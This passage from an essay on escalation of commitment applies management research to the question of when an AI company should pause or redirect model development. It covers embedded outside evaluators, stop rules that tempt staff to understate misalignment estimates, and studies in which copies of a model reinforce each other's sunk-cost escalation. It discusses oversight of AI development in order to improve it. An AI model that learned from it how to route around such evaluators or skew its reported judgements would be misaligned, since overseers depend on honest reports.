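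Judging decisions by how people made them, as Bowen advised, is still useful, partly because a company that reviews only the releases that went wrong will learn nothing from the ones where it took an unreasonable risk and no harm followed.

### When the remedy discourages honest reports

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank's attempt to limit escalation in its commercial lending. When a lender rated a borrower as riskier, the bank watched the loan more closely and could give it to a different decision-maker, both of which are standard recommendations for limiting escalation. But the researchers found that lenders were also reluctant to give a borrower the worse rating when it would trigger these measures, so the policy gave them a reason to overlook problems the bank wanted them to report.

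Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old safety policy created a similar incentive. A strict stop rule could do the same, because staff who know that an estimated 10% chance of misalignment stops the company may find reasons to write 9%. Such rules can still be useful, but the person who reports the estimate should not suffer when it is high.

If reviewers are present all the time, nobody has to admit to a problem in order to summon them. Amodei committed Anthropic to something like this in September 2026. A team of outside evaluators would get ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its finished models and the processes used to train them. He mentioned METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an example of who might do this, and compared the arrangement to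 banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

Evaluators inside the company could see things that outsiders can't, such as training runs that continued after a doubtful result. They could also check whether staff look for flaws in reassuring findings as hard as they do in worrying ones. Evaluators who visit only after an incident will mostly see the bad news that the company could not avoid.

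The duties that Amodei lists for evaluators do not include stopping a training run, though, so their influence depends on what they can publish and on whether anyone acts on it. He wants governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators, which would make the reports easier to compare and make it harder for any one company to end them. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to feel connected to its leaders, like the successors in Gunia's experiments. Rotating them would help, but they would take some of what they had learned with them. A small team could also read only a fraction of the research that thousands of AI agents produce.

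### How failing projects end

*Cutting Your Losses*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines de-escalation as any reduction in commitment to a chosen course of action, which includes redirecting a project as well as abandoning it. This matches how projects often end, since managers seldom announce that the whole project was a mistake.

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey (1999) interviewed information systems auditors about troubled software projects that organizations had turned around or stopped. People in many roles could start this de-escalation, including senior managers, auditors and outside consultants. The auditors were recalling cases from their own careers, so the interviews are better evidence about how de-escalation happens than about how often it does.

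Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the automated baggage system planned for Denver's new airport, in which thousands of small carts were to run on tracks between the terminal and all three concourses. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but the system was not ready. In the spring of 1994, the city showed it to reporters, who watched carts collide and bags fall out and burst open. The delay was costing roughly $1 million a day.

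Montealegre and Keil divide what happened next into four phases:

1. The city recognized that it had a problem, which the public failure made very hard to deny.
2. It re-examined the project, with the help of Logplan, a German consulting firm that had no part in the original choice.
3. It looked for an alternative and found an ordinary one: conveyor belts, and tugs pulling carts.
4. It carried out an exit. In August 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, announced that the city would build a conventional system for about $50 million.

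The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. The city called the conventional system a backup and kept the automated one for a single concourse, where United Airlines used it until 2005, so nobody had to say that the city had scrapped its showpiece. Keeping part of a bad system for ten years may not have been good value, but it probably made the decision easier to announce. If observers trust leaders who persist, as Dorison and colleagues found, leaders benefit when an exit doesn't look like a retreat.

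The $50 million backup also paid for itself quickly. Delay cost $1 million a day, so the backup was worthwhile if it opened the airport 50 days sooner. By the time Denver stopped, the project had been heading for failure for many months, so the case shows more about how organizations stop than about how they stop in time.

### A second plan for an AI company

An AI company has no equivalent of the tugs and carts that Denver's airport used as a backup for its automated baggage system. The company would probably earn less if it stopped developing more capable systems than if it continued, and most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster would go to people outside it. A second plan could still help leaders picture and discuss stopping, though it can't make stopping profitable.

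Much of the plan could be practical, covering what Agent N and its human colleagues would work on during a long pause, which products would fund it, how the company would keep its researchers, and what it would tell investors and governments. The company could also rehearse a pause by saving a half-trained model, moving its staff and computing power to alignment work for a few weeks, and recording what went wrong. Anthropic may already have learned some of this from its pretraining delay in November 2026.

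Redirection is the more likely form of exit here. A company could keep using AI to do alignment research but no longer train a successor until the research is finished. Its leaders could truthfully say that they still believed in much of the original idea. But "redirection" can also describe a change that reduces nothing, such as moving to a new training method while capability grows just as fast. A company could guard against this by saying beforehand which activity would shrink and by how much.

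Public promises might also help leaders save face. A leader who has said for a year that the company will stop if its reviewers miss too many errors keeps their word by stopping. Amodei's promise to stop gives him little of this protection because it includes no test for when to stop.

### Would an AI adviser help?

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether an AI system, which has no career to protect and no past decisions to defend, is a good judge of whether to continue. It put Staw's case to o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, in 6,500 trials that gave the model different roles. In the first five rows of the table, the division that had received the original money was doing badly.

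| Role of the model | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first investment itself | 500 | Gave the failing division 23% of the new money |
| Took over from a predecessor | 500 | Gave it 26% |
| Advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest | 500 | Never agreed |
| One copy decided and another advised | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two copies decided as equals | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
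| Played an executive under heavy personal pressure | 2,000 | Gave the failing division 68.95% of the money on average |

Staw's students gave a failing division about 65% of the money when they had chosen it themselves. The model behaved differently when working alone, giving slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited. After good results, it gave the division more than 70%, whether it had chosen or inherited it. This looks sensible, although the case gives no evidence that a recovering division is the better investment.

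The adviser's record is weaker than it first appears. After bad results, it rejected every proposal to reinvest, but it also rejected 87% of proposals to move the money to the other division. After good results, it backed only 6% of proposals to stay with the successful division and 86% of proposals to leave it, the opposite of what the model did when it invested the money itself. The adviser may therefore have been reacting to something in the wording of the proposals. An adviser that rejects almost every plan after bad results will rarely support escalation, but it can't help an organization choose between plans.

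The results for pairs are the most worrying for a delegated alignment plan, in which many copies of one model work together. Copies that discussed the decision as equals for three rounds nearly always backed the failing division. The paper predicted that discussion would matter but doesn't explain why equal partners did so much worse. Agreeable models may have reinforced whatever the first speaker said. The trial counts are consistent with the reported statistical test, but the figures for how the pairs divided the money don't add up, so only the escalation rates are usable.

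In the last version, the model played a vice-president who had championed the failing division for over two decades. His share options depended on it, his job was at risk, he was going through a divorce and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model may have just been acting the part well. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so Barkett and colleagues can't say which of them mattered. The trials also amounted to far fewer than 2,000 separate judgements, since at least half of them ended in one of two exact figures, 64.61% or 83.60%.

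Results from one small 2025 model are enough to show that an AI system may judge an investment objectively in one setting and badly in another, so a company shouldn't trust an AI adviser just because it did well alone. They don't show how the much more capable models of late 2026 would behave. The researchers also didn't test subtler faults, such as reading evidence selectively or letting a standard drift, which would matter more at a decision point than how a model divides $20 million.

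Newer studies of biased judgement in AI models are broader, but they still test older models than those in use. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used some of the same tests, including ones for sunk cost, on three models that were already old. A feature designed to provoke a bias shifted the models' answers on judgement tasks by an average of 3 to 8 percentage points.

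Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Prompts that warned a model about the problem helped with some kinds of bias, such as always picking the first option on a list, but made judgement answers 4.4% less accurate. Changing the model's internal activity worked better, reducing biased answers by 26% to 32%. But correcting judgement biases this way lowered one model's scores on ordinary tests by up to 19 points. They report results for judgement biases together, so it is unclear how well either method works on sunk costs alone.

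Malberg and colleagues gave each model two versions of every problem that differed only in the feature meant to cause the bias. A company could test its own AI adviser the same way, by showing it the same safety evidence once with the history of the plan and once as a proposal that nobody has started. If the advice to continue depends on the history, it is influenced by something that has no bearing on whether the next system is safe. The company could also swap the labels, so that the worrying results appear to favour stopping in one version and continuing in the other.

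An adviser that passed could still be wrong in the same way as the researchers if it came from the same model. Using a competitor's model would reduce that risk, but the company would have to show its most sensitive evidence to a rival's system. It could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, but the adviser would then be some months behind the systems it was judging.
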